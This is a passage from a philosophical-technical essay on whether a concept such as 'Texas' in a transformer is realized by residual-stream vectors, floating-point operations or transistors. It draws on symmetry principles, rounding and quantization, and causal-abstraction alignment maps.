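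*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives a general form for such correspondences, in which each high-level variable has a set of low-level variables and a map from their values to its own. The map can be partial, so some low-level values correspond to no high-level value. In the residual stream, the obvious low-level variables are the coordinates, but the Texas reading is a mixture of two coordinates. If we rotate the axes suitably, it becomes a single coordinate, so the list of low-level variables depends on the axes.

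### Two lists for one vector

The rotation R from the earlier examples turns the two-dimensional state (3, 4) into (5, 0). Suppose someone treats these two lists of coordinates as candidates for P. Either list is enough to determine the answer, given the weights written in the same axes. If the lists were distinct causes, the ban on overdetermination would require us to reject one, but any reason for rejecting one would apply equally to the other.

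The lists (3, 4) and (5, 0) can describe the same vector in different bases, so they are not distinct causes and neither can exclude the other. Similarly, when a lorry 4.2 metres high gets stuck under a bridge with a clearance of 4 metres, its height of 13.8 feet is not a second cause that competes with its height in metres.

The two lists guarantee each other, because anyone who knows R can calculate either from the other. P guarantees M, but M does not guarantee P, since many vectors have the same Texas reading. So showing that the lists are not rivals does not show that M and P are not.

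Rotating the state and the weights together only changes the description of the network, while rotating the state alone is an intervention. Similarly, converting a height from metres to feet requires changing both the number and the unit. If we rotate the state from (3, 4) to (5, 0) and leave the weights alone, the reading along (0.6, 0.8) is 3 instead of 5. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) reports a check of both cases. When the weights compensated for the rotation, the discrepancy was about 10⁻¹⁴, and when they did not, the network computed a different function.

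A single coordinate needs conversion too. The vector's second coordinate is 4 in the original axes, but in the rotated axes the vector is (5, 0). The original second axis is the direction (0.8, 0.6) in the rotated axes, and projecting (5, 0) onto that direction gives 4. The original value can therefore still be recovered, although it is no longer the second coordinate.

Sweeney tested conversions of this kind on working models by reordering stream coordinates and flipping their signs. One test used steering vectors, which researchers add to the stream to shift a model's behaviour. The converted vectors' effects matched the originals to within 0.0001, even though the positions of their ten largest coordinates no longer overlapped. Another test used a small trained update that enables a model to classify the sentiment of sentences. The model's accuracy was 94.5 percent before conversion and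 94.4 percent after a full conversion. When Sweeney converted the order but not the signs, accuracy fell to 52.3 percent, about the same as without the update.

### What varies under a symmetry

Two descriptions of one vector need no special principle to count as equivalent, but a model and its rotated copy are a harder case because they are separate networks with different weights. For cases like this, philosophers of physics have the principle that only quantities that stay the same under all of a theory's symmetries should count as real. Simon Saunders calls this the Invariance Principle, and Read and Møller-Nielsen take their standard statement of it from him in *Redundant Epistemic Symmetries*. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) gives the example of absolute position. Moving everything in the universe ten metres east would leave every distance and every observable event unchanged, so on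 this principle absolute position is not a physical feature of the world.

Michael Redhead called the mathematical excess "surplus structure". *Gauge Symmetries, Symmetry Breaking, and Gauge-Invariant Approaches* (2021) notes that, on one widespread understanding, the term covers any case in which several mathematical representations correspond to one physical state. Even the ordinary use of coordinates in spacetime physics would then count, and the use of coordinates in the residual stream is closely parallel.

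The principle needs a restriction, which Ismael and van Fraassen (2003) give in *Symmetry as a guide to superfluous theoretical structure*. If every transformation that respects the laws counted as a symmetry, we would have to treat all physically possible worlds as one, because some such transformation connects any two of them. In their example, a world contains three objects, each either a black triangle or an orange square. Exchanging the two kinds respects the laws but visibly changes the world. They therefore count a difference as superfluous only if the transformation that produces it preserves both the laws and everything observable. Rotating the stream and the weights together meets both conditions if we take the network's computation as the laws and its outputs as what is observable.

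Ismael's later chapter *Symmetry and Superfluous Structure* offers a more direct test, on which structure is superfluous if it plays no role in supporting a system's dynamical behaviour. In a model computed exactly, the choice of axes for the residual stream is superfluous by this test, because attention and the neurons respond only to projections onto the directions in their weights.

Read and Møller-Nielsen are more cautious. They think a symmetry between two models gives us at most a reason to look for a clear account of the situation both describe. For the stream, that account is easy to give. The situation is a vector with a certain length, at certain angles to the directions that the network's weights pick out. Read and Møller-Nielsen also argue that the claim that symmetric models describe the same situation and the claim that only invariant quantities are real don't imply each other.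 The case against treating coordinate lists as rivals needs only the first of these claims.

In *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, François and Ravera try to write transformers in rotation-invariant terms from the start. They replace the vectors at the token positions with the Gram matrix, a table of all the dot products between them. If two positions hold (3, 4) and (1, 2), the table contains their squared lengths, 25 and 5, and their dot product, 11. Rotating both vectors together to (5, 0) and (2.2, 0.4) leaves the table unchanged. In their prototype, attention scores depend only on this table.

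One proposal keeps the vectors but derives the axes from them. The first axis is the direction along which the vectors are largest overall, and each later axis is the direction along which they are next largest, at right angles to the earlier axes. A model and its rotated copy then get the same coordinates, except that each axis can point either way and that ties in size leave some axes undetermined. The proposal is mathematical and has no benchmarked implementation.

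The Gram matrix would not be enough to identify the Texas state in an existing transformer. If we rotated the vectors at every position without changing the weights, the matrix would stay the same but the model's answers would change. The invariant description must also include the vectors' relations to the weights, such as the Texas reading.

The size of a reading is not fully invariant either. Normalization divides out a vector's length, so if we double everything that the embedding, attention and the MLPs write to the stream, every output stays the same but the Texas reading goes from 5 to 10. By the same principle, only the reading relative to the vector's length is a feature of the state. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) shows that a network could scale the stream by a different factor at each layer and compute the same function. But such a network would need an extra multiplication in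 its skip connections, so its architecture would be different. Whether we can compare reading sizes between layers therefore depends on which changes we count as only redescribing the network.

### The list in memory

The strongest reason to prefer one list is that the machine stores it. A computer running the original model has 3 and 4 in its memory, one running the rotated copy has 5 and 0, and an engineer can print these numbers. Moving the origin of a physicist's coordinates, by contrast, changes nothing in the world. On this view, one basis is physically real, and the list in that basis is the real P.

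Read and Møller-Nielsen's criticism of Ismael and van Fraassen strengthens this objection. Ismael and van Fraassen define superfluous structure by what people can perceive directly. Read and Møller-Nielsen reply that differences we can measure but not perceive would then count as superfluous, which they find absurd. Rotating the model changes the contents of the computer's memory, which are measurable, so rotation is not a symmetry if a symmetry must preserve every measurable feature of the machine. The principle therefore shows only that the axes are surplus to the network's computation, not to the hardware.

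The reply is that the stored list is one way of holding the vector. A computer can hold the same vector as (3, 4) with weights in the original axes, or as (5, 0) with weights in the rotated axes. The list alone does not determine the vector, since (5, 0) with the original weights gives a Texas reading of 3. The stored numbers are real, but it does not follow that their axes are part of what it is to represent Texas.

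This reply is convincing if the lists are descriptions. But "the list" can also mean the pattern of electrical charge in memory, which is a physical event. That pattern realizes the vector, as the notes realize the amount, and many other patterns could realize the same vector. So although the reply removes the competition between coordinate lists, the pattern can still compete with the vector, just as the vector competes with the Texas state.

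The reply also assumes that every way of holding the vector works equally well. This is false under coarse rounding, as Kaul and colleagues found when they rounded weights to four bits. In *GaugeQuant*, Bento and Seabra (2026) fine-tuned two models while learning rotations that spread out large activations, and compared each with a control fine-tuned the same way without rotations. The rotations made no difference to perplexity at 16 bits but a large difference with 4-bit weights.

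| Model | Version | Perplexity at 16 bits | Perplexity with 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Control | 9.56 | 27.69 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Rotated | 9.56 | 16.76 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Control | 4.08 | 13.22 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Rotated | 4.08 | 5.45 |

Bento and Seabra measured perplexity on a single passage of 2,048 tokens and rotated vectors inside attention and the MLP, whereas the outliers that Kaul and colleagues removed were in the stream itself. Even 16-bit arithmetic is inexact, and in *Gathered, Not Admitted* the layer-by-layer rescaling drifted by about 3 percent at that precision. If a model's answer depends on rounding, a complete explanation of that answer has to include the stored axes.

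### Which layer and which position

Each layer adds to the stream and can remove something only by writing an opposing vector. If an early layer writes a vector for Texas and the later layers add only vectors at right angles to the Texas direction, the reading along that direction is the same after each later layer. A model with 32 layers could then have more than 20 vectors at one position that are equally good candidates for P.

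Residual-stream vectors at different layers do not compete, because they occur one after another. The vector after layer 10 helps to cause the vector after layer 11, and Kim's ban on overdetermination concerns simultaneous causes. Similarly, thirst that lasts a minute is realized by a series of brain states, one for each moment. Choosing a layer therefore means choosing a moment. The choice is arbitrary, but it does not affect the exclusion argument, which takes the same form at each layer.

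One could avoid the choice by treating the whole sequence of vectors as P. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) similarly treats the stream as a dynamical system that evolves over the layers. But a sequence that runs to the end of the network also contains the vectors that produce "Austin", so P would include part of P* unless one specifies an earlier endpoint.

Some single vectors are also ineligible as realizers because they come too late in the network. In the 12-layer models that Oskin trained, the token that the model finally predicted became its leading candidate for good at layer 9.2 on average. The late layers wrote most of the answer as new content and carried the earlier content forward. The last vector may therefore contain both Texas and Austin, but no later layer can use its Texas part to find the capital, so a vector can have a Texas reading without being a cause of the answer.

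Readings are also harder to compare across layers than the example suggests. All layers share one set of axes, so the same direction can be measured at every layer, but the direction that represents a concept can change. Oskin found that the directions of a model's concepts turned together by about 29 degrees from each layer to the next. A single rotation, fitted to the activations and not to the concepts, accounted for 93 percent of the variation in the concepts' positions at the next layer, compared with 76 percent assuming no movement. If the Texas direction turns by 29 degrees, an activation with a reading of 5 along the new direction has a reading of only about 4.4 along the old one, and the gap can grow over further layers. A shared rotation preserves the angles between concepts, so the angles between Texas, California and the other states are a better guide to what persists than a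 fixed direction.

Vectors at different token positions raise a different problem, because they exist side by side after the same layer. Attention copies information between positions, so Texas could be represented both at the word "Dallas" and at the last word of the question, where the model produces its answer. If either copy would be enough without the other, they overdetermine the answer, as two members of a firing squad can overdetermine a death, and neither has to be the one real cause. If the last position has no copy yet, the vector at "Dallas" matters only because later attention layers will read it.

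An experimenter can tell these cases apart by replacing the vectors at only one position. Zhou and colleagues did part of this in their experiment on capitals, where they replaced only the vectors at the country's name. To test whether a second copy would have been enough, they would also have to replace the vectors at the answer position alone, and then at both positions together. If the copies are redundant, P is a set of vectors at several positions, and intervening at only one position can leave the Texas state in place.

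## Floating-point operations and transistors as the realizer

Mathematically, a residual-stream vector is a list of exact numbers, but a chip holds only approximations to them, which it computes with a specific series of additions and multiplications. That series is a more concrete candidate for P than the vector because the machine actually performs it. It also includes details that the vector leaves out, such as the order of the additions, and these details occasionally change a model's answer.

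### Rounding and the order of addition

Chips keep most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, a binary version of scientific notation. A 32-bit number has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the power of two) and 23 for the fraction (the binary digits after the point). The number 5, for example, is 1.25 × 2², so the chip stores a plus sign, a code for the exponent 2 and the fraction 0.25 in binary. The 23 fraction bits give about seven significant decimal digits. Language models mostly run in 16-bit formats. A common one, bfloat16, also has eight exponent bits but only seven fraction bits, which give fewer than three significant decimal digits.

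After each operation, the chip rounds the result to a number that the format can hold. Near 100,000,000, the 32-bit numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1 has no effect. The order in which the chip combines three numbers can therefore matter:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) = 1

In bfloat16 the same thing already happens at 256, because the next number that the format can hold is 258.

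Most rounding errors are much smaller. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives the example of adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, where a different order changes only the last two bits of the 32-bit result. But small errors are very common. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He added eight numbers whose exact sum is zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

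### Many ways to compute one product

Most of a transformer's arithmetic consists of matrix products, and each entry of a matrix product is a long sum. In a model with 4,096 stream coordinates, computing wₖ · r for one neuron takes 4,096 multiplications and 4,095 additions. The chip can add the terms in order, or it can divide them among several cores, which are processing units that work in parallel, and then add the partial sums. For example, if the four products to add are 100,000,000, 1, −100,000,000 and 1, the exact total is 2.

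| Order of addition | Result in 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|
| Left to right | 1 |
| First two, last two, then the two partial sums | 0 |
| First and third, second and fourth, then the two partial sums | 2 |

The choice of instruction can also affect the result. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes the fused multiply-add, which multiplies two numbers, adds a third and rounds once, where separate instructions would round twice. The number of chips can affect the result too. If a model is too large for one chip, engineers split its matrices over several, which then combine their partial sums.

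A single run also mixes number formats. For example, *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami et al., 2024) compresses Llama models to four bits. In its MLP, the chip multiplies 4-bit integers, adds the products as 32-bit integers and converts the totals to 16-bit floating-point numbers. The normalization step uses 32-bit floating point.

Many different series of floating-point operations can compute the single product Wr. This resembles multiple realization, except that rounding keeps the series from all producing exactly the same vector. We could count the rounded numbers as the vector, in which case adding in a different order can put a different vector in the stream. Or we could count a small region around the exact values as the vector. The choice makes little difference for the Texas state, because a reading of 5.0001 represents Texas as well as a reading of 5 does.

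### Eighty answers to one question

Rounding can nevertheless change what a model writes. A language model normally picks each token at random according to its scores, but when a setting called the temperature is zero, it always takes the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should always produce the same text. Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

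All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), the likely reason is that rounding differences are usually too small to change which token scores highest, but they can when two candidates are almost tied. The answers can then drift further apart because the model is continuing different texts. The effect is greatest in reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps, because an early difference can lead to a different line of reasoning and final answer.

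When He multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most language models, every result was identical to the last bit. He also points out that the operations a language model uses to produce text normally contain no step whose order depends on which core finishes first. These findings count against the explanation many engineers gave, that the order of addition on parallel hardware depends on which core finishes first.

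The cause He identified was the batch size. A server processes requests from many users together, and the software splits up the sums in whatever way is fastest for the current number of requests. He showed this by multiplying a matrix of 2,048 rows by a second matrix, then multiplying only the first row by that same second matrix. The two results for that row differed by as much as 1,669. The matrices' entries ran from −1,000 to 1,000, so the sums contained large terms that cancelled, which worsens rounding errors.

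The order of addition can also depend on how much of a text the server has already processed. Suppose the server adds terms in blocks of 32. If 128 tokens arrive together, they fill four blocks. If 80 are already cached and the server handles the 48 new ones separately, the 128 tokens take up five.

Thinking Machines Lab then rewrote the operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. With the fixed order, a smaller model took 42 seconds to answer 1,000 short requests, compared with 26 seconds on the standard software. LMSYS, which develops the serving software SGLang, also names varying batch sizes as the largest source of differences between runs in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

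In some models, other people's requests can have a larger effect than rounding. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, called experts. *DiFR* (2025) notes that when an expert's capacity is limited, which experts process a token can depend on the other texts in the batch.

Causal closure for a network would require the weights and earlier activations to fix each activation. They don't fix its last digits, which also depend on how busy the server is. He points out that the server as a whole is deterministic, since the same set of requests always gives the same set of answers. Closure could therefore hold for the whole batch together with the serving software, or for one run if we ignore the last digits. Ignoring them does no harm if "Austin" leads the other candidates by a wide margin.

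### Rotating before rounding

In exact arithmetic, rotating a model's residual stream does not change what the model computes. Ashkboos and colleagues add the condition "assuming sufficient precision", which is not met at four bits.

To round a vector with their method, the chip divides the vector's largest absolute value by 7, the largest number a signed 4-bit integer can hold, to get a step size. It then rounds every coordinate to a whole number of steps. (They also clip the largest values slightly, which the example below leaves out.) One large coordinate therefore makes the step too coarse for the others.

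Rotating the vector first can help. Ashkboos and colleagues use Hadamard matrices, whose entries differ only in sign, so each new coordinate combines all the old ones with weights of equal size. In four dimensions, the entries are all ½ or −½.

| | Without rotation | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Vector to round | (20, 1, 1, 1) | (11.5, 9.5, 9.5, 9.5) |
| Step size | 2.86 | 1.64 |
| Stored integers | (7, 0, 0, 0) | (7, 6, 6, 6) |
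| Vector after undoing the rounding and rotation | (20, 0, 0, 0) | (20.5, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8) |

The rotation approximately preserves all four coordinates, including the three small ones that would otherwise be lost. If a feature such as Texas depended on the small coordinates, only the rotated model would still represent it.

Engineers can merge a rotation of the residual stream into the weights, but not a rotation of the MLP's hidden values, because the nonlinear function comes between the weight matrices. Ashkboos and colleagues therefore have the chip compute the neurons' activations and then rotate them during the run, just before the output matrix, whose weights include the reverse rotation. As a result, the numbers that the chip rounds and multiplies at this point are mixtures of neuron activations, even though the architecture privileges the neurons.

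Compressed to four bits in this way, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a perplexity of 3.79, compared with 3.32 at 16 bits. The choice of rotation also matters. *SpinQuant* tested 100 random rotations of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which all give the same model at full precision. At four bits, the best of the 100 scored 13 percentage points higher on reasoning tests than the worst. The average score at four bits was 64.0 percent with a rotation trained for the purpose and about 37 percent with no rotation, compared with 66.9 percent at 16 bits.

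Even the signs of the coordinates can matter. Some methods spread 16 levels evenly between a vector's smallest and largest coordinates. The rotated vector (11.5, 9.5, 9.5, 9.5) spans a range of only 2, so the levels are about 0.13 apart. If the second and fourth coordinates had the opposite sign, the range would be 21 and the levels would be 1.4 apart. Gim, Kim and colleagues found this problem in real models (*SignRot*, 2026). One token in the smaller Llama 2 had a hidden value of 1,510, far larger than any of its 11,007 other hidden values. After a rotation with random signs, this value added about 14.4 to half of the new coordinates and subtracted about 14.4 from the other half, leaving a wide gap between the two groups.

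Gim and colleagues fixed this by choosing the signs so that the large value contributes with the same sign everywhere. This lowered the perplexity of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 at four bits from 6.16 to 5.88. The best method they tested reached 4.86, compared with 2.86 for the model at 16 bits, so a good rotation reduces the damage from rounding but doesn't remove it.

Another approach is to train models that never develop outliers. He, Noci and colleagues, in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, did this for a 125-million-parameter model by changing the architecture and the optimizer. Rounding to eight bits raised its perplexity only from 14.71 to 14.87, while the ordinary version's rose from 16.00 to 63.4. Limited precision does not explain why outliers arise, as Elhage and colleagues found, but outliers can make a model perform much worse at low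 precision.

The lists (3, 4) and (5, 0) describe the same vector using different axes, but a chip rounds the coordinates along particular axes. If P is the series of floating-point operations, then P depends on the choice of axes. A model and its rotated copy therefore have different realizers for the Texas state, and at four-bit precision these can lead to different answers.

### Where a neuron is on a chip

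The arithmetic runs on transistors, tiny switches that let current through or block it. A few of them make a logic gate, which combines two bits into one, and gates make up the circuits that add and multiply. A current AI chip has tens of billions of transistors.

Unlike a neuron in a brain, which is a particular cell that stays in one place, a neuron in a language model has no fixed place on the chip. When a GPU computes an MLP layer, the software arranges the results in a table with one column for each neuron and one row for each token position. It then divides the table into tiles, for example of 128 rows by 128 columns, and assigns them to cores. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each layer, so 128 token positions take 112 tiles. When there are more tiles than cores, a core that finishes one tile takes another. The same multiplying circuit can therefore work on neuron 512 of layer 6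 and, moments later, on a different neuron in a different layer.

The rows of a tile can also come from different users' texts. A circuit that helps compute a Texas state for one user may next compute part of a recipe for another. The weights stay in a fixed place in memory while the server is running, but the chip overwrites the activations as it computes. The next time somebody asks about Dallas, the Texas state may be in other memory cells or on another chip.

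So a transistor-level P can only be the electrical state of whichever parts of the hardware held the relevant numbers on that occasion. Finding those parts requires knowing how the software laid out the vector in memory. Even then, which number the charges represent depends on the instructions that use them. The 32 bits that stand for 1.0 in floating point stand for 1,065,353,216 if the chip reads them as an integer. So P guarantees the Texas state only together with the program, just as a vector does only together with the weights.

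### Disabling transistors one at a time

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) examines the gap between transistors and what a computer does. It tests whether the standard methods of neuroscience work on a system that people already understand. Jonas and Kording simulated the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, from a reconstruction that other researchers had made by photographing the chip under a microscope. The simulation covered all 3,510 switching transistors and ran three games from around 1980: *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

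Jonas and Kording modeled one experiment on lesion studies, in which neuroscientists examine what an animal can no longer do after losing part of its brain. They disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether the system still drew the first frame of each game.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game affected | 1,565 |
| One game failed | 186 |
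| Two games failed | 200 |
| All three games failed | 1,560 |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.) A neuroscientist might conclude that the 186 include "Donkey Kong transistors" and "Space Invaders transistors". Jonas and Kording call this conclusion grossly misleading. Each transistor helps carry out a simple function, such as adding two bits, and none is specialized for a game. A game fails without that transistor if its code happens to need the function before the first frame.

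Recording the transistors' activity was no more helpful. A few transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that these transistors had no direct role in setting it. The results from all their methods looked much like findings about real brains but didn't reveal the chip's organization into registers, adders and gates.

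This study examined a simple, classical chip that carries out one program step by step. Its games ran from code written by people, whereas a language model's behaviour depends mostly on learned weights. But going from transistors to functions should be even harder for a language model on a GPU, because the hardware is vastly larger and each part serves more purposes. A transistor stuck on in one of a GPU's multiplying circuits could corrupt numbers belonging to many neurons, layers and users. The damage would depend on how work was scheduled on the chip, and would not remove a concept as the Texas and California interventions do when they replace a group of features.

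The experiment also makes it harder to define P by which parts are necessary. A transistor can be necessary for *Donkey Kong* without representing anything about it. Likewise, many of the transistors a language model needs to answer "Austin" must be ones it needs for every other answer.

### Bit flips and causal closure

Causal closure is the premise of the exclusion argument that transistors satisfy best, because their switching is a physical event. The voltages at a transistor's terminals determine whether it conducts, and those voltages come from other transistors, the memory and the power supply. The transistor level is the only one of the four where closure is almost literally true.

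At higher levels, it holds only while the hardware works as designed. A particle produced by a cosmic ray can strike a memory cell and switch it from 0 to 1 or back, which is called a bit flip. Suppose a model in the rotated axes stores its Texas state as (5, 0), and a particle flips one of the 32 bits that encode the 5.

| Bit that flips | New value | Texas reading |
|---|---|---|
| Last bit of the fraction | 5.0000005 | 5.0000005 |
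| Sign | −5 | −5 |
| Highest bit of the exponent | about 10⁻³⁸ | almost 0 |

The model could now have no trace of Texas, and nothing in its weights or earlier activations would explain why. The new activation has a cause, but a description of the network does not include it, so the network version of closure is false for that run. The effect also depends on the axes. In the original axes the state is (3, 4), and flipping the highest exponent bit of the 3 gives almost exactly (0, 4), which lowers the Texas reading only to 3.2.

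A failing chip or a researcher can do the same kind of damage on a larger scale. When a researcher replaces the Texas features with California features, the new activations have a cause outside the network's own computation. On the chip, though, the replacement is just more instructions and more transistor switching, with ordinary electrical causes.

How close a network's activations come to being causally closed depends partly on how well the machine is built. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits so that it can repair a single flipped bit, and adding numbers in a fixed order keeps other users' requests from changing the last digits of the result.

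The transistor level is not perfectly causally closed either, because cosmic rays and heat can also affect what a circuit does. A description that included every cause would have to cover the atoms of the chip and its surroundings, and the causal drainage objection starts from this point.

These failures don't give the Texas state any causal power that its realizer lacks. When the bit flip removes the reading, it also removes the Texas state, so supervenience still holds. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri's reconstruction of Kim's argument does not use closure, so it would apply to the activations even on a run with a faulty memory cell.

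### What distinguishes Texas from Ohio

The lower levels are more closed, but they are worse at describing the high-level state. Compare the question about Dallas with the same question about Cleveland, which should take the model through Ohio to Columbus. If the two prompts have the same number of tokens and the server handles them in the same way, then in a model without mixture-of-experts layers the chip carries out the same multiplications and additions in the same order. A list of the operations alone would therefore be identical for Texas and Ohio. Only the numbers that the operations act on differ, and those are again the weights and activations.

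The transistors behave differently in the two runs, since otherwise the answers could not differ. But no electrical pattern is common to all Texas runs and absent from all Ohio runs. Rotating the model changes the bits that encode its stream vectors but not the Texas reading. Changing the number format also changes the bits and, apart from rounding, leaves the reading the same. The same model can also run on very different hardware. *SpinQuant* reports running an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a laptop processor, and Llama models also run on GPUs. A Texas run on the laptop and a Texas run on a GPU can have less in common electrically than a Texas run and an Ohio run on the same machine.

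A defender of the transistors can reply that the exclusion argument requires only that P be sufficient for the effect. The voltages in one run are enough to produce "Austin", whether or not anyone can say what they have in common with the voltages in another. That reply is fair for a single run, but the physical description alone does not identify which runs contain the Texas state. To identify them, an engineer with a complete record of the voltages would have to work out which memory cells held the vector, convert their contents into numbers, and take the dot product with the Texas direction.

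## How much freedom there is in matching a feature to the network

The engineer's procedure for finding the Texas state in a record of voltages is an alignment map, a function from a network's internal states to the values of a high-level variable. Any claim that a low-level state realizes a high-level one relies on such a map, whether the low level is transistors, operations, neurons or vectors. If we can choose the map freely enough, almost any state could count as a Texas state, so such a claim means little until we know which maps are allowed.

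### Intervening at both levels

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal description is true of a more detailed system. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets it out for neural networks. It treats both the simple description and the network as causal models, which consist of variables and rules that compute each variable from the others. In the Dallas example, the high-level variables are the city, the state, the request and the answer. One rule gives the state from the city, and another gives the answer from the state and the request. An intervention replaces a rule with a fixed value. If we set the state to California and the request is for a capital, the answer is "Sacramento", whatever the city is. In the network, the variables are activations and the rules are the arithmetic of its layers.

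An alignment gives each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables, with a map from their values to its own, and can leave some low-level variables unassigned. The high-level model is an abstraction of the network if two procedures always give the same result. In the first, we intervene on the network, run it, and map its final state to the high level. In the second, we map the intervention to the high level and run the high-level model. If L is the network, H the high-level model, i an intervention on L, ω(i) its high-level counterpart and τ the map between states, the condition is

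τ(run of L under i) = run of H under ω(i).

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task about four objects in two pairs. The answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, checks whether the second does, and compares the results. They built a network by hand to carry it out. In a simplified version, the objects a, b, c and d are each 0 or 1, and the hidden units are ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), ReLU(c − d) and ReLU(d − c). The first two units add up to D₁, which is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, and the other two add up to D₂ in the same way. The network answers yes if

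|D₁ − D₂| − 0.99 D₁ − 0.99 D₂

is zero or less. The alignment assigns the variable "the first pair matches" to the first two units and counts it as true when both are zero.

To test this, we run the network on one input, the base, but replace the values of the first two units with their values from a run on another input, the source.

| Run | Hidden units | Network's answer | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
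| Base (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | No | Match, no match: no |
| Source (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0, 1, 0, 0 | No | No match, match: no |
| Base with the source's first two units | 0, 1, 0, 1 | Yes | No match, no match: yes |

Copying values from another run in this way is called an interchange intervention. Lindsey and colleagues did something similar when they took California features from the question about Oakland. Networks rarely match the algorithm on every swap, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the two give the same answer.

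### Learning a rotation

The hand-built network has separate neurons for each pair, but a trained network doesn't have to. Suppose a layer with two coordinates stores two facts, a and b, each as 0 or 1, along axes turned by the rotation R from the earlier examples. Later layers undo the rotation and answer yes only if the two values add up to 2. The layer's state is then (0.8, 0.6) when a = 0 and b = 1, and (1.4, −0.2) when a and b are both 1.

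If we take the first as the base and copy a from the second, the answer should change to yes. Copying the first coordinate gives (1.4, 0.6), which the network decodes as (0.36, 1.48). These sum to 1.84, so the answer is still no. Copying the second coordinate also fails. But if we undo the rotation, copy a, and rotate again, we get (1.4, −0.2), and the network outputs yes. The layer therefore encodes a, but not in any single coordinate.

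Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation by training. The researcher picks a layer, a high-level algorithm, and the number of rotated coordinates to reserve for each of the algorithm's variables. The method rotates the activations of the base and the source with an orthogonal matrix, copies the reserved coordinates from the source to the base, rotates back, and runs the rest of the network. It then adjusts the matrix, but not the network's weights, by gradient descent so that the network's answers come closer to the algorithm's.

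In a network trained on the pairs task, researchers found no set of neurons that matched the two-step algorithm, but they did find a match after applying a learned rotation to a hidden layer. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, by Geiger, Harding and Icard, treats this as typical because gradient descent tends to spread variables over shared neurons.

### Any algorithm in any network

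A rotation is a modest kind of map. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one, and any reversible function could take its place. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* what happens without the restriction. They proved that some map then makes any algorithm for a task an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
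- Different inputs never produce the same state in any layer.
- In every layer, some state leads to each possible answer.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in a suitable order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are not very demanding. Sutter and colleagues also proved that transformers with random initial weights satisfy the second with probability 1, if their numbers have unlimited precision.

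The proof depends on the fact that a network with countably many inputs reaches only countably many states, even counting those produced by copying values between runs, while the set of all vectors is uncountable. Sutter and colleagues first choose a map that makes each new coordinate a unique code for the entire state. Since no two inputs share a state, any one coordinate identifies the input and therefore determines the value of any variable in any algorithm.

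An interchange intervention then combines a coordinate from one run with coordinates from another, usually giving a list that no input produces. The map must still translate this list back into a vector, but nothing so far determines which one. Sutter and colleagues choose a vector that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires. An unused one is always available, because uncountably many vectors lead to each answer.

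Nobody would propose that a language model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas with an algorithm that goes from Dallas to its telephone area code, 214, and then to Austin. But there is a map under which copying the "area code" from a prompt about Oakland makes the model answer "Sacramento", because the map translates the copied values into a vector that has that effect. The map itself does the computation that the algorithm is supposed to describe.

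This exact construction needs coordinates with unlimited digits. A 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible values, so it can't encode every prompt by itself. The theorem also guarantees only that a map exists, not that anyone could find it, so the experiments are a better guide to real networks.

### What flexible maps can do in practice

Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map: one that leaves the neurons as they are, a learned rotation, and a non-linear map computed by a reversible neural network. On the pairs task, rotations matched the two-step algorithm well in the early layers of a small trained network and much less well in the third. With the non-linear map, accuracy was almost perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the choice of map. The most complex map also reached over 80 percent accuracy on untrained networks with random weights.

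They repeated this with Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm finds which name is repeated, then picks the other. With non-linear maps, the algorithm fit randomly initialized models of every size with 100 percent accuracy. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but with an eight-layer map the algorithm fit it with near-perfect accuracy at every stage of training. A random model can't do the task, so it doesn't satisfy the theorem's last condition, and the map must be supplying the missing ability.

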